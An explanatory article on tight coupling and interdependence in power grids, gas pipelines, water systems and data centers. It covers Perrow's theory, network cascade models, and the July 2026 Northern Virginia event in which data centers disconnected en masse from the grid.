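# Tight coupling and AI in power grids and other interdependent infrastructure

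## What tight coupling means and how infrastructures depend on one another

In the study of accidents, a system is tightly coupled when trouble in one part spreads to the next before anyone can step in, because there is little slack (spare time, stock or capacity) to absorb it. In a loosely coupled system, stocks, delays or alternatives let one part fail for a while without stopping the others. The sociologist Charles Perrow gave "tight coupling" its present meaning in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, which grew out of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Engineers later applied the idea to power grids, gas pipelines, telephone networks and other infrastructures that depend on one another. The data centers that train and run AI models now draw enough power to disturb the grid that supplies them, and the operators of grids, networks and supply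 chains are handing some of their control to AI.

### Coupling and complexity

Perrow wrote that in a tightly coupled system "processes happen very fast and can't be turned off" (quoted in *Digitally Connected Infrastructure System Resilience*, a 2017 British literature review from the National Infrastructure Commission). His later encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*, lists the signs of such a system. Its steps cannot wait and always run in the same order, and only one method reaches the goal. Supplies, equipment and staff have little to spare. Buffers and substitutes exist only where a designer put them in beforehand, whereas people in a loosely coupled system can often improvise some. A system does not count as tightly coupled if everything in it happens slowly on the scale of human thinking, according to a *Book Review* of Perrow's 1984 work written for a university course.

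A power station that burns natural gas and keeps no fuel on site is more tightly coupled to its fuel supply than a coal station of the same size with a stockpile beside its boilers. Gas plants have practical reasons for keeping no stock. According to *The Natural Gas Grid Needs Better Monitoring*, in Issues in Science and Technology, tanks for one day's compressed gas would enlarge a plant's footprint by at least 10%, and only a quarter of American gas plants can switch to oil without shutting down.

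A 460-megawatt gas plant, the median size for the efficient combined-cycle type, burns almost three million cubic feet of gas an hour, measured at atmospheric pressure. Suppose it sits at the end of a five-mile branch pipe, sixteen inches across, with gas at 1,000 pounds per square inch, and its turbines need 675, as one common General Electric model does. If a valve shuts at the far end, the plant can keep running until the pressure has fallen by 325 pounds per square inch, or about 22 atmospheres. The pipe holds some 37,000 cubic feet, so the usable gas is 37,000 × 22, or roughly 810,000 cubic feet at atmospheric pressure, which lasts about sixteen minutes. A break farther up a large pipeline might take hours to affect the plant, because more gas lies in between. If the railway serving a coal plant stops, a sixty-day stockpile, which is not unusual, gives the operator that long to find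 another supplier or wait for the trains, provided the coal does not freeze.

Coupling describes how quickly and surely a problem in one part of a system spreads to others. Perrow distinguished it from complex interaction, which concerns whether people can foresee or follow what is happening. Linear interactions occur in an expected sequence, or are visible even when unplanned. Complex interactions occur in an unfamiliar sequence that people cannot see or cannot immediately understand. A dam is tightly coupled and linear, because the failure of one component soon causes others to fail and the reason is clear. A university is complex and loosely coupled, because unexpected things happen often but somebody can nearly always find a substitute teacher or reverse a bad decision.

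Perrow worried about systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. No design, machine, procedure or operator is perfect, so small failures occur constantly, and engineers add alarms, backups and buffers to catch them. Occasionally two or more small failures combine in a way that no designer foresaw and get past the safeguards. Loose coupling gives staff time to work out what went wrong, but in a tightly coupled system the failures spread while they are still working it out.

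Three Mile Island was Perrow's main case. The pumps that carried heat away from the reactor stopped. Emergency pumps started, but valves that maintenance workers had left closed two days earlier blocked the flow. A relief valve then stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. All of this took thirteen seconds. The operators then cut back the emergency cooling water, as their training required, which made things worse. Three of the four failures had happened before, and Perrow held that the staff would have handled any one of them easily on its own.

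Perrow also argued that such systems need both central and local control, and he saw no way to provide both without an expensive redesign. Tight coupling requires central decisions because events move fast and only the top of the organization has a view of the whole. But the interactions are also complex, so decisions need to be made on the spot by people who can work out what a small, unusual failure is doing.

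Perrow called such accidents "unavoidable" only in the sense that nobody can reduce their probability to zero. The National Infrastructure Commission review notes that the theory gives no timescale, so a plant that runs for forty years without a system accident does not refute it. This makes the theory hard to test. Perrow also conceded that the notorious accidents from 1984 onward, including Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, were not of this kind but resulted from large, avoidable mistakes. Proponents of a rival school, high reliability theory, trust in training, learning from experience and safety goals at every level of an organization. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against accidents and near misses in the American nuclear arsenal and found high reliability theory inadequate, though this account of his verdict comes from Perrow,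 who had a side in the dispute.

### Where the power grid fits

Power lines don't store electricity, so generators must supply at every moment what customers draw. Batteries and reservoirs help only if they can deliver or absorb power right then. Operators track the balance mainly through frequency, the number of cycles the alternating current completes each second, which is normally 60 in North America and 50 in most other places. When demand exceeds supply, the spinning generators slow down and the frequency falls; when supply exceeds demand, it rises. Generators on a connected grid turn in step, so the frequency changes across the whole grid. According to a 2018 article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, a disturbance in Atlanta could appear in frequency measurements in Albany, New York.

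Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current through the wires, is more local. It sags near a short circuit or at the end of an overloaded line but may be normal a few hundred miles away. If frequency or voltage strays too far, automatic equipment disconnects lines, generators or customers to protect them, often within seconds or less, which leaves operators no time to discuss it.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow charted systems by how tightly coupled they were and how complex their interactions were. Perrow classed power grids, dams and rail transport as tightly coupled but linear, and nuclear and chemical plants as tightly coupled and complex. The grid was therefore not one of Perrow's leading candidates for an unavoidable accident. The National Infrastructure Commission review warns that these classifications were one person's judgment of American systems at that date. It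 holds that infrastructure systems now have both tight coupling and complex interactions, especially when digitally connected. The review argues this from definitions rather than measurements, partly by citing the growing links between infrastructures.

However, generators are interchangeable, which loosens the grid's coupling, according to the article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine. When demand is low, electricity from a hydroelectric dam does as well as electricity from coal. If the gas plant in the example runs out of fuel on a mild spring night, another plant takes over and customers notice nothing. On the coldest evening of the year, when every available plant is already running, no other plant can take over, so the same grid is more tightly coupled than on the spring night.

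### How one infrastructure depends on another

The usual vocabulary for links between infrastructures comes from *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001), an engineering magazine article. Argonne National Laboratory's *Analysis of Critical Infrastructure Dependencies and Interdependencies* still uses the article's main categories, and CISA, the US agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure security, still teaches its basic distinction between a dependency and an interdependency.

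A dependency runs one way, whereas in an interdependency each side needs the other. A gas-fired power plant depends on the pipeline that supplies it, but the pipeline doesn't depend on the plant if the compressors that push the gas along burn some of that gas themselves. If the compressors are electric, the pipeline needs the grid, which needs the gas plant, which needs the pipeline.

Rinaldi and colleagues sorted the links between infrastructures into four types. A physical link carries a material output from one infrastructure to another, such as coal from a railway to a power station. A cyber link carries information, such as the readings from distant substations that a grid control room relies on a telecommunications network to deliver. A geographic link exists when infrastructures are close together, such as a gas main and a power cable that cross a river on the same bridge. A logical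 link is any other kind, including links through markets and regulation. For example, a jump in the price of gas leads power companies to burn more coal, which increases traffic on the railways.

The geographic type fits awkwardly because if the bridge falls, gas and power fail together even though neither needs the other. The definition allows this because it requires only that one infrastructure's state influence the other's or be "correlated" with it. Two systems in the path of the same flood will be correlated even if they exchange little or nothing.

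Type is one of the framework's six dimensions, which Frédéric Petit and Duane Verner describe in *Critical infrastructure interdependencies Assessment*, published in World Security Report. The operating environment covers outside conditions that affect the links, and infrastructure characteristics are the features of each system. State of operation is the condition a system was in when the incident occurred. For example, a hospital doesn't need diesel deliveries until the power fails and its emergency generator starts. Type of failure describes how damage passes between systems. Perrow's ideas apply to the remaining dimension, coupling and response behavior.

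Rinaldi and colleagues used the terms tight and loose to describe the "relative degree" of interdependency between infrastructures. The pipeline and the gas plant, at sixteen minutes, are more tightly coupled than the railway and the coal plant, at sixty days. They also adopted Perrow's contrast between linear and complex interaction, and added coupling order, the number of steps between a disturbance and its effect. In the California power crisis at the start of the century, power cuts interrupted pipelines carrying jet fuel, a first-order effect. Stocks then ran down at the terminals that supply airports, a second-order effect, and airlines began to plan for a shortage, a third-order effect. An airline manager who studied only the airline's own suppliers would have noticed its dependence on the fuel terminals but missed its dependence on the power grid.

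### Closing the loop

When pipeline compressors run on electricity, a drop in gas pressure can cause further drops. The first drop shuts down a gas plant. If other generators have spare capacity, the failure spreads no further. If they don't, the grid operator must cut off some customers to keep supply and demand equal. If those customers include a compressor station, gas pressure falls further and more gas plants shut down. Spare generators, a coal plant with a full stockpile, or a rule that exempts compressor stations from blackouts would each break this cycle.

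Most of this happened in the southwestern United States in February 2011, as Issues in Science and Technology recounts. Extreme cold froze water vapor at gas wellheads and hit power plants that were unprepared for it. Over four days, 152 generating units at 60 Texas plants failed to deliver the power promised, and more than three-quarters of the units that reported forced outages ran mainly on gas. On the first night, over 8,000 megawatts were lost, 12% of the installed capacity. The grid operator began rolling blackouts, which stopped electric compressors on a pipeline running west from wells that had not frozen, and some 28,000 gas customers in New Mexico lost their supply. This account does not show that the blackouts also reduced the gas supply to Texas generators. In California, however, power cuts did reduce gas production, which left less gas for generating units. NREL, the American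 renewable energy laboratory, describes the same feedback as a hazard wherever compressors, gas storage and gas extraction rely on the grid.

Failures that loop back to the infrastructure where they began seldom appear in collections of press reports on infrastructure failures, where most disruptions spread in only one direction. But the slack that prevents these loops can shrink without anyone deciding to reduce it. Schaper and Xie, in *A Conceptual Model for Analyzing the Impact of Natural Gas on Electricity*, a study of the 2021 Texas blackouts, attribute the growing interdependence of the state's grid and gas system partly to the steady closure of coal plants. When a coal plant closes, the grid also loses the reserve of fuel stored there.

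The framework separates three kinds of failure, all of which occurred in February 2011. In a common-cause failure, one event directly disables several systems, as the cold did to wellheads and power plants. In a cascading failure, a disruption in one infrastructure causes a failure in another, as when the blackouts stopped the compressors. In an escalating failure, a disruption in one infrastructure worsens a separate disruption in another, as when the loss of the compressors worsened a gas shortage in New Mexico that frozen wells had already caused. Power engineers use "cascading" more narrowly, according to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, for a run of dependent component failures that weakens the power system itself. Counting the frozen wells and frozen power plants as a cascade would overstate how tightly gas and electricity are coupled, and could lead to spending on the link between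 them when both needed insulation.

### What the framework leaves unmeasured

"Relative degree" is useful for comparing two links but for little else. Rinaldi and colleagues offered no unit of coupling, no threshold at which loose becomes tight and no way to calculate the probability of failure from a description of the links. Their categories also can't be used to predict whether an added link will spread failure or contain it. In *The Next Catastrophe* (2007), Perrow approached that question through the concentration of industry, and others have used network models. Later work has mostly added categories. Shamsi and Helmrich (2025) sorted 50 proposed kinds of interdependency in *Interdependency classification*.

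Estimating how much damage a scenario would cause requires models of the actual networks. The CIP Report (2016) describes how Argonne models gas and electricity together. A damage model first lists the facilities the scenario could affect. One program then calculates the power outages and another the gas outages. The two run in turn, each using the other's results, until the results stop changing. Estimating how often to expect the scenario also requires a record of past failures.

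For American gas and electricity, that record covers power plants much better than pipelines. Between January 2012 and April 2016, power plants reported about a thousand outages a year for lack of fuel, affecting one plant in five, according to Issues in Science and Technology. A search of emergency filings with the federal energy regulator for 2012 to 2015 found 17 pipeline events, only one of which was a service interruption that could have affected a power plant. The pipeline safety agency's database is fuller, but the only automatic reporting trigger tied to a pipeline's operation is an unintended release of three million cubic feet of gas, about an hour's fuel for the 460-megawatt plant. The plant's owner must report a half-hour loss of just 2% of output, equivalent to 30,000 cubic feet. A pipeline fault can therefore stop a power station without appearing in the pipeline records.

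## Perrow's argument against concentration, and when added links spread or contain failure

Perrow's 1984 book was about why systems fail, while *The Next Catastrophe*, published in 2007 after the September 11 attacks and Hurricane Katrina, is about why each failure does so much damage. Perrow went through dozens of American disasters and concluded that well-run organizations would have avoided most of them or greatly reduced the harm. But he did not expect organizations to become well run. According to a 2008 review in American Scientist, he argued that workers and managers fail at their jobs, executives knowingly make harmful choices, and regulators leave existing standards unenforced. He wrote that prevention "will always fall short, sometimes alarmingly so" (quoted in Lewis Branscomb's 2007 review, *Risky business*, in Issues in Science and Technology).

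Perrow held that concentration determines how much each failure can destroy, which is what matters if failures will keep happening. He meant concentrations of energy (dams, and stores of explosive, toxic or flammable material), of people living near them, and of economic and political power. His remedy was to "shrink the targets" by keeping less hazardous material in one place, settling fewer people in risky areas and loosening the hold of large companies on infrastructure. In *The Next Catastrophe*, he applied this argument to electricity, computer systems, and the chemical and food industries.

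Perrow was concerned with how systems are organized as well as their size. His later essay *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012) contrasts vertically integrated systems with modular ones, a distinction he took from the economist Herbert Simon. The units of a modular system can fail or be tested separately. His historical example was textiles. The giant mills of nineteenth-century New England were efficient but vulnerable to fires, floods and slumps, whereas the equally large industry around Philadelphia was made up of small firms, and when one ran out of orders its workers moved to another nearby. American law kept commercial and investment banking in separate firms from the 1930s until 1999, and Perrow thought the end of that separation was one of the things that magnified the 2008 crisis.

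Shrinking a target can limit the worst accident even when it doesn't lower the expected loss. Suppose a city keeps 100 tons of chlorine at one site, with a 1% chance each year of losing all of it. If the city splits the stock equally among ten sites with the same odds, accidents become ten times as frequent and a tenth as large. The expected loss stays at one ton a year, but the worst single accident falls from 100 tons to 10. The expected loss may rise if small sites can't afford good safety staff. Splitting the stock also achieves little if one flood, or one fault in shared control software, can affect all ten sites at once.

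### The grid and the internet

In his chapter on electricity, *Disastrous Concentration in the National Power Grid*, Perrow blames deregulation and long-distance trading. American utilities had built most of their lines to connect their own power stations to their customers, and their ties to neighboring utilities were mainly for mutual help. When deregulation let producers sell to distant buyers, those ties began to carry everyday trade. This used up slack the grid had kept for emergencies, because a tie that is already full can't deliver much help.

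The chapter's main case is the blackout of August 14, 2003. Shortly after 2 p.m. on a warm day, several heavily loaded lines in northern Ohio sagged into overgrown trees and shut down, as Scientific American's *Preventing Blackouts* (2007) recounts. No alarm alerted the operators at FirstEnergy, the local utility, because the alarm software had stopped working, and nobody there had noticed. The power shifted to other lines and overloaded them. The failure spread from Ohio to Michigan and then to Ontario and New York, and about 50 million people lost power. Bondank and Chester (2020) write that the causes included high demand, poor tree-trimming, limited redundancy and bad communication between operators. They also note that managers did not understand the sequence of events until a task force reconstructed it.

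The 2003 blackout supports the first step of Perrow's argument better than the later ones. FirstEnergy failed at ordinary tasks, but the damage spread because the lines were connected, and they would have been connected whoever owned them. The American grid already consists of more than 3,200 separately owned grids, according to *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011). Breaking up utilities would increase the number of control rooms that have to communicate with each other, and communication between control rooms was one of the things that failed in 2003.

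Perrow's chapter on the internet is about dependence on a few suppliers, especially what he called the Microsoft "monoculture". When most computers run the same operating system, one virus can disable most of them. This is closer to a common-cause failure than to a cascade, because a machine running different software would be safe even if it were connected to all the infected ones. Concentration therefore causes harm here even without tight coupling between the machines, and the remedy is more varied software rather than fewer connections.

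### What reviewers disputed

American Scientist's reviewer thought the grid and internet chapters had new information but objected that Perrow never defined vulnerability, relied heavily on newspapers and made factual errors, such as placing a South Carolina senator in Florida. The more serious objection was that spreading out people and infrastructure only transfers the risk to other places, groups or times. That fairly describes the chlorine example, where the expected loss doesn't change, but it omits the worst case, which was Perrow's subject.

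Ben Wisner, in *A web of disasters waiting to occur* (Times Higher Education, 2007), complained that Perrow did not explain why economic power was becoming concentrated, and that Perrow had left out the radical conclusion of the 1984 book, that some systems should not be built at all. However, Perrow wrote in 2012 that existing nuclear plants, which cannot be made modular, should be abandoned.

Perrow wanted a stronger government to break up private concentrations, but he recognized that this was politically out of reach, so he proposed shrinking the targets instead. In Issues in Science and Technology, Branscomb objected that nobody will shrink the targets either if executives have other priorities and governments don't regulate. Branscomb put more hope in repairing trust between companies and government.

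Some engineers accepted Perrow's premise but drew a different conclusion. Three months after the blackout, Talukdar, Apt and colleagues (2003) argued in *Cascading Failures* that no measures can eliminate large grid failures, and proposed keeping essential services running when the grid fails. A hospital with a generator and a week of fuel is loosely coupled to the grid, however large the grid is. Protecting services this way is much cheaper than redesigning an industry, and engineers can test it by switching off the mains.

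### A model in which links only do harm

None of this settles whether more links between infrastructures mean more cascades. Network models can at least show what the answer depends on. In the best known, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, which Nature published in 2010, took two networks of equal size, for example power stations and the computers that control them. Each station depends on one computer and each computer on one station. The model then runs as follows:

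1. Remove a random share of the power stations, and with each one its partner computer.
2. Find the largest connected cluster of stations. Every station outside it stops working, and so does its computer.
3. Find the largest connected cluster among the remaining computers. Every computer outside it stops working, and so does its station.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing more fails.

Let *p* be the share of nodes that survive step 1, *k* the average number of links each node has within its own network, and *P* the share still working at the end. In a large network wired at random, the chance that none of a node's links leads into the working cluster is e^(−kP). A node in a single network works if it survives step 1 and has at least one link into the working cluster, so P = p(1 − e^(−kP)). In the coupled pair, it needs such a link in both networks, so P = p(1 − e^(−kP))².

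Because its bracket is squared, the second equation has a solution above zero only when *p* is at least 2.4554/k, whereas the first has one whenever *p* is greater than 1/k. With four links per node, a single network keeps a working core until 75% of its nodes are gone, since 1/4 = 0.25. The coupled pair collapses once about 39% are gone, since 2.4554/4 = 0.61. The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) explains that a single network's core shrinks smoothly to nothing, whereas the pair's core collapses suddenly. At four links per node, 31% of the pair's nodes still work just above the threshold and practically none just below it.

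A single network with a few highly connected hubs is known to withstand random failures well, because most of them hit minor nodes. Buldyrev and colleagues also found that coupling two networks reverses this result, because a hub in one can depend on a poorly connected node in the other and fail when that node fails.

These results follow from how the model defines a link. A link between the two networks can only pass on failure. There are no batteries or delays, so the coupling is as tight as it could be. A group of stations cut off from the main cluster loses power even if it has its own generators and customers. The model also has no overloads. The 2010 version uses the Italian blackout of September 28, 2003 as a real example, in which failed power stations knocked out internet nodes, which in turn disabled more stations. The European grid operators' investigation found a different sequence,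 which can be explained without the internet. A Swiss line carrying power toward Italy arced to a tree, the load moved to a second line and overloaded it, and Italy soon lost its imports. Voltage and frequency then collapsed within minutes.

### Links that share load or carry control

Brummitt and colleagues modeled networks in which links carry load away from overloaded nodes. Grains of sand, which stand for load, land on random nodes. A node with as many grains as it has links topples and sends one grain along each link, which may topple its neighbors. The researchers joined two networks of 2,000 nodes each, giving every node a chance *c* (*p* in their paper) of a link to the other network, and dropped two million grains.

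As *c* rose from 0.001 to about 0.075, the chance of a cascade toppling more than half of a given network fell by 70%, because the other network absorbed part of the load. Beyond that point the chance rose again, because load had more paths back. A moderate number of links was therefore best for a network whose owner cared most about large cascades. Small cascades became more common with every added link. The largest cascades across both networks combined also grew, mainly because the extra links let the system hold more load. Redirecting existing links instead of adding new ones largely eliminated that growth.

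The two owners may prefer different values of *c*. When one network had three internal links per node and the other four, the weaker one did best with *c* near 0.05 and the stronger with *c* near 0.3. Brummitt and colleagues acknowledge that their sandpile model doesn't follow the laws of electric circuits, so these values shouldn't be applied to a real grid. But the National Academies' *Terrorism and the Electric Power Delivery System* (2012) gives a similar warning about real grids, where badly planned transmission lines can cause congestion and make other parts of the grid less reliable.

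*Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014) kept the pairing of power and communications but calculated how electricity would flow. It used a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes and 2,886 lines, or about 2.42 links per node. Under Buldyrev's formula, two random networks that sparse would have no working core even before anything failed, because 2.4554/2.42 is greater than 1. Real grids are not wired at random, and when a line fails, its power moves to parallel paths, so the next failure may be hundreds of miles away rather than at a neighboring node.

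The researchers removed 5% of the nodes at random and varied the share of grid nodes with a communication link. Once a minute, a control center collected readings over those links and worked out the smallest cuts in demand and generation that would relieve the overloaded lines. They tried three versions:

| Version | What happens to communications in a blackout | Effect of more links |
|---|---|---|
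| Ideal | Batteries keep them running | Fewer large blackouts |
| Non-ideal | A node may fail when its area loses power, and the control center can no longer reach equipment behind it | Fewer large blackouts |
| Vulnerable | As in the non-ideal version, but a failed node also shuts down the generators and customers at its location | More large blackouts |

Linking every node was the best design in the first two versions, and linking none was best in the third. Korkali and colleagues found no intermediate optimum like the one in the sandpile model. The second and third versions differ in how generators are designed to respond when they lose contact with the control center. If a generator keeps running, the link is worth having even though it sometimes fails, but if the generator shuts down, each added link gives it another way to fail. Korkali and colleagues call the third version unrealistic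 because engineers design against it.

Their optimistic results also depend on assuming that the control center never miscalculates and can always identify which readings are missing. In 2003, FirstEnergy's control system failed without alerting its operators, and none of the three versions includes an operator who trusts an out-of-date screen.

### Power and water in Phoenix

More recent work models realistic equipment instead of abstract nodes. Hoff, Sparks and colleagues built artificial but plausible power and water networks for Phoenix, Arizona, in *Cascading failure propagation and perfect storms in interdependent infrastructures* (2025). They used public data because utilities keep their real maps confidential. The power network had 302 transmission lines, and the water network had 46 pumps serving 47,115 delivery points. In each run, one to four lines failed at random. Software then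 recalculated the power flows, and any line loaded beyond a set limit also failed. Pumps stopped when their substation lost power, and a second program calculated the water pressure.

In 89% of the 120,000 runs, the first failures caused no outage at any substation or in the water system. About 3.69% of the runs (4,427) ended in what Hoff and colleagues describe as large cascades across both systems. But that figure includes every run in which a pump lost power, even the 996 in which no more than 36 delivery points lost any pressure. At the other extreme, one pattern of pump failures that occurred 393 times lowered the pressure at 36% of delivery points and pushed 9% of them below 40 pounds per square inch, the model's minimum for adequate service.

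The researchers ran equal numbers of trials with lines failing at 115%, 135% and 245% of their rated load, and cascades almost disappeared at 245%. A different mix of limits would have changed the percentages, so they are not the odds of a disaster in Phoenix. The simulation does suggest that most disturbances die out, and that the few that spread far tend to involve the same few substations and pumps. A city could put backup generators at those pumps first. The model can't show whether coupling does more good than harm, because its water network depends on the power network but supplies nothing to it.

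Weather can affect both systems joined by such a link. A newer Phoenix model, described in the Center for Hydrologic Innovations' *EMS Publication* (2026), simulates wind bringing down the power lines that supply stormwater pumps while rain is falling. The storm then both cuts power to the pumps and causes the flooding they were meant to prevent, so a count of cascades based on ordinary demand on the pumps would understate the harm.

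### Operators who improvise

People can also supply slack that doesn't appear on a network map. Starting in 2001, during California's power crisis, Emery Roe and Paul Schulman studied the control room of the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's transmission grid. Deregulation had split up the utilities that had planned generation and transmission together, and the operators often had to balance supply and demand with whatever they could find at short notice.

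Roe and Schulman's 2008 book, *High Reliability Management*, describes how the operators adapted to changing conditions. On calm days with plenty of spare generating capacity, they relied on reserves. When conditions were volatile but options remained, they improvised, using a different combination of generators and power flows each time. The most dangerous state was high volatility with few options, when each fix might make the next problem worse. As a last resort, they ordered rolling blackouts, which stabilized the grid by cutting off some customers. The control center in Korkali's model does roughly the same, but the people in California worked with incomplete information and had to telephone for help.

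In their *Preface for Reliability and Risk*, Roe and Schulman describe the view in normal accident research that the technical properties of such systems make organizational design and management ineffective against failure. The California study is evidence against such a strong claim, at least for one control room over a few years. It also gives a reason to worry about removing slack for efficiency, because operators need that slack to improvise.

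Perrow did not deny that some people run dangerous systems well, but he doubted that society could count on it. He cited the owner of the Fukushima nuclear plant, which admitted in 2012 that it had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis and had trained its workers poorly. The California operators don't refute his theory of unavoidable accidents, because the theory concerns complex systems and he had classed power grids as linear. They would count against it only if deregulation had made the grid complex, as Roe and Schulman's account implies.

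Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) fault both schools for confusing reliability with safety. A grid operator who cuts off a city district to save the rest of the network has made the supply less reliable and the system safer. An operator who keeps every customer connected by using up the last reserve has done the opposite, even though no outages will be recorded that day.

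## How data centers disturb the grid that feeds them

Northern Virginia has the largest collection of data centers in the world. Three times since July 2024, many of them have disconnected from the grid at the same time after a fault on a single power line. In the largest event, on July 22, 2026, demand fell by about 3,800 megawatts, roughly what eight of the gas plants in the earlier example could supply. Two weeks later PJM, which operates the grid from New Jersey to Illinois, and Dominion, the local utility, presented their measurements, which are some of the best evidence on whether data centers have become a tightly coupled part of the grid.

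### The Virginia event of July 22, 2026

At 7:56 a.m., a wire on a 230-kilovolt line pulled free of the metal sleeve that held it. Dominion's preliminary findings, included in PJM's account, *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), attribute the failure to overheating at a connection with badly tightened bolts. The loose wire caused a short circuit, which lowered the voltage nearby. Circuit breakers disconnected the line within two to three cycles of the current (33 to 50 milliseconds), as they should.

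Breakers then reconnect a line automatically, because many faults, such as a lightning strike, are over a moment later. This fault was permanent, so every attempt produced a new short circuit and a new dip in voltage. Dominion's timeline runs as follows:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:56:09 | The line opens, recloses at once and opens again |
| 7:56:25 and 7:56:30 | The breakers at each end reclose in turn and open again |
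| 7:56:33 | 2,970 megawatts of data centers leave the grid |
| 7:57:25 and 7:57:30 | The breakers at each end reclose once more, then lock open |
| 7:57:40 | Another 1,099 megawatts leave; a capacitor bank switches off |
| 7:57:54 to 7:59:55 | Two more capacitor banks switch off and two reactors switch on |

Voltage normally falls along a heavily loaded line, and utilities install capacitor banks to raise it. When the first data centers left the grid, the lines carried much less current but the capacitors were still connected, so voltage climbed above normal. According to PJM, the second group of data centers left in response to this high voltage. Automatic protection and human operators then brought the voltage down by switching off capacitors and switching on reactors, which lower voltage.

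PJM's total load fell from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts in about a minute, and frequency rose to 60.092 hertz. The operator told power plants to produce less, and the imbalance between supply and demand was back within limits in nine minutes. The rules allow 30. The data centers returned to grid power within half an hour. A private network of 1.4 million sensors picked up voltage disturbances as far away as Chicago, according to *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026), a Reuters report from the same day.

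The two waves add up to 4,069 megawatts, yet PJM's load fell by only 3,779 and Dominion's by 3,869. Some sites may have returned to the grid before the second group left it, or other demand may have risen with the voltage. The timings also conflict, since PJM's readings show the whole drop by 7:56:45, almost a minute before Dominion's second wave. The preliminary findings therefore establish the total loss better than the size and timing of each wave. Dominion planned to complete a formal root-cause analysis in September 2026.

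### A common cause, then a cascade

The first wave of disconnections was a common-cause failure. The data centers had similar protection settings and experienced the same voltage dips, so each would have disconnected even if the others had stayed connected.

NERC, the reliability body for the North American grid, reviewed the July 2024 disconnection and found that some sites were set to count voltage dips. Typically, three dips within a minute switch the site to backup power, where it stays until someone reconnects it by hand. Dominion's timeline of the 2026 event lists four short circuits in the 24 seconds before the first wave. Counters of this kind would explain why so many sites disconnected at almost the same moment, although the August findings don't list the sites' settings.

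The second wave looks like a cascade, in which the first group's disconnection raised the voltage and the higher voltage made the next group disconnect. In Dominion's timeline, however, the breakers reclosed onto the fault twice more in the 15 seconds before the second wave, so some sites in that wave may have been reacting to new voltage dips. PJM's timeline would rule this out, because it shows the entire load disconnected 40 seconds before those attempts. How much of the event counts as a cascade therefore depends on which timeline is right.

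Either way, the coupling here is unusual. Batteries and diesel generators make a data center less dependent on the grid, as they would a hospital, but the grid still depends on the data center to keep drawing the power that plants are producing for it. The same backup equipment lets the data center drop its whole demand, leaving the grid's other users and suppliers to absorb the imbalance. In the earlier example, sixteen minutes of gas gave a power plant's staff some time to react. Here, 2,970 megawatts of demand disappeared without warning 24 seconds after the first fault.

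### Why owners choose sensitive settings

A data center's owner has good reasons to disconnect from the grid early. A widely used industry curve specifies that computer equipment should survive a complete loss of voltage for only 20 milliseconds, less than the 33 to 50 that Dominion's breakers took. Batteries cover the gap, but they hold only minutes of power, and several dips in a row may mean that a real outage is coming. It is safer to start the diesel generators while the batteries are still full, because a false alarm only burns a little diesel, while waiting too long could crash thousands of customers' machines.

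Seen from inside a data center, July 22 went well. POWER Magazine points out that the trouble on the grid doesn't appear as a problem in a data center's own event log, and gives this as the reason the industry took so long to treat it as one. A single site disconnecting doesn't harm the grid, but many sites disconnecting at once does, and no owner can see that from one building.

PJM's committee chair, Emanuel Bernabeu, was more critical of the data centers, arguing at the August meeting that the breakers had cleared the fault normally and that the data centers were "disconnecting too early". Grid operators had the same problem with wind and solar plants, whose electronics also used to cut out during minor disturbances. That experience suggests engineers can often fix the problem by changing settings. In a slide from a February conference on large loads run by NERC (2026), equipment makers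 recommend that a site stay connected as much as possible and restore its demand quickly after a short interruption.

### Smaller and larger precedents

The July 2024 event began in much the same way. A lightning arrester, which protects a line from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line and left a permanent fault. About 70 data centers withdrew, according to *A New Threat to Power Grids* by Blunt and Hiller (2026) of the Wall Street Journal. PJM puts the loss at about 1,500 megawatts, and another of the same size followed on February 17, 2025. Neither caused a crisis. The 2026 loss was about two and a half times as large as either.

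The next disconnection could be even larger, because PJM serves about 10,000 megawatts of large computational loads and forecasts up to 30,000 more by 2030. But a short circuit lowers voltage mainly nearby, so the size of the loss depends heavily on where the new sites are built. In the two clusters that disconnected in July, demand peaks at about 4,250 megawatts in Loudoun County and 2,190 in Prince William County. This is the kind of concentration Perrow worried about. If the same 10,000 megawatts were spread across PJM's territory, a single voltage dip would be far less likely to affect all of it at once.

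The blackout in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025 shows how rising voltage and disconnections can reinforce each other until a grid collapses. Voltage on the Spanish grid was high and hard to control that day, and many wind and solar plants ran in a mode that did not adjust to it. According to European grid operators' reconstruction, generators began to disconnect, some because their protection detected excessive voltage. Losing plants that had been helping to hold voltage down made it rise further, and more plants disconnected. More than 2,000 megawatts of generation tripped in about 20 seconds, and the whole peninsula lost power a few seconds later. Automatic equipment cut off customers to halt the fall in frequency, but this also reduced the load on the lines, which tends to raise voltage.

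AI played no part in that blackout, which is only partly comparable to the Virginia event. Frequency fell in Spain because generators disconnected, whereas it rose in Virginia because customers did. Spain's grid was also smaller and more isolated. It was carrying only about 25,000 megawatts, a quarter of PJM's load on July 22, and has weak links to the rest of Europe, while PJM is part of a grid that covers most of eastern North America. The loss of demand that PJM absorbed in nine minutes could have been far more dangerous on a grid that was smaller or more isolated.

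PJM reported in August that the Virginia event had no significant effect on reliability. By November, when it was asking regulators for new powers, it was calling such transfers "serious threats to the reliability and safety of the grid". Both descriptions can be fair, because the second is about what might happen, but the measurements so far support only the first.

### How much of this is AI

Servers that train AI models disconnect from the grid in the same way as servers that store photographs, because the protection equipment covers the whole building. Dominion says the two Virginia clusters carry 70% of the world's internet traffic. That figure is hard to verify, but the sites clearly do a lot of ordinary computing. Neither PJM nor Dominion divided the lost load into AI and other uses. Cryptocurrency mines can behave similarly, and *Large Load Risk*, from the Texas reliability body Texas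 RE, mentions a NERC review of load losses there. AI probably contributes to these events mainly by increasing demand.

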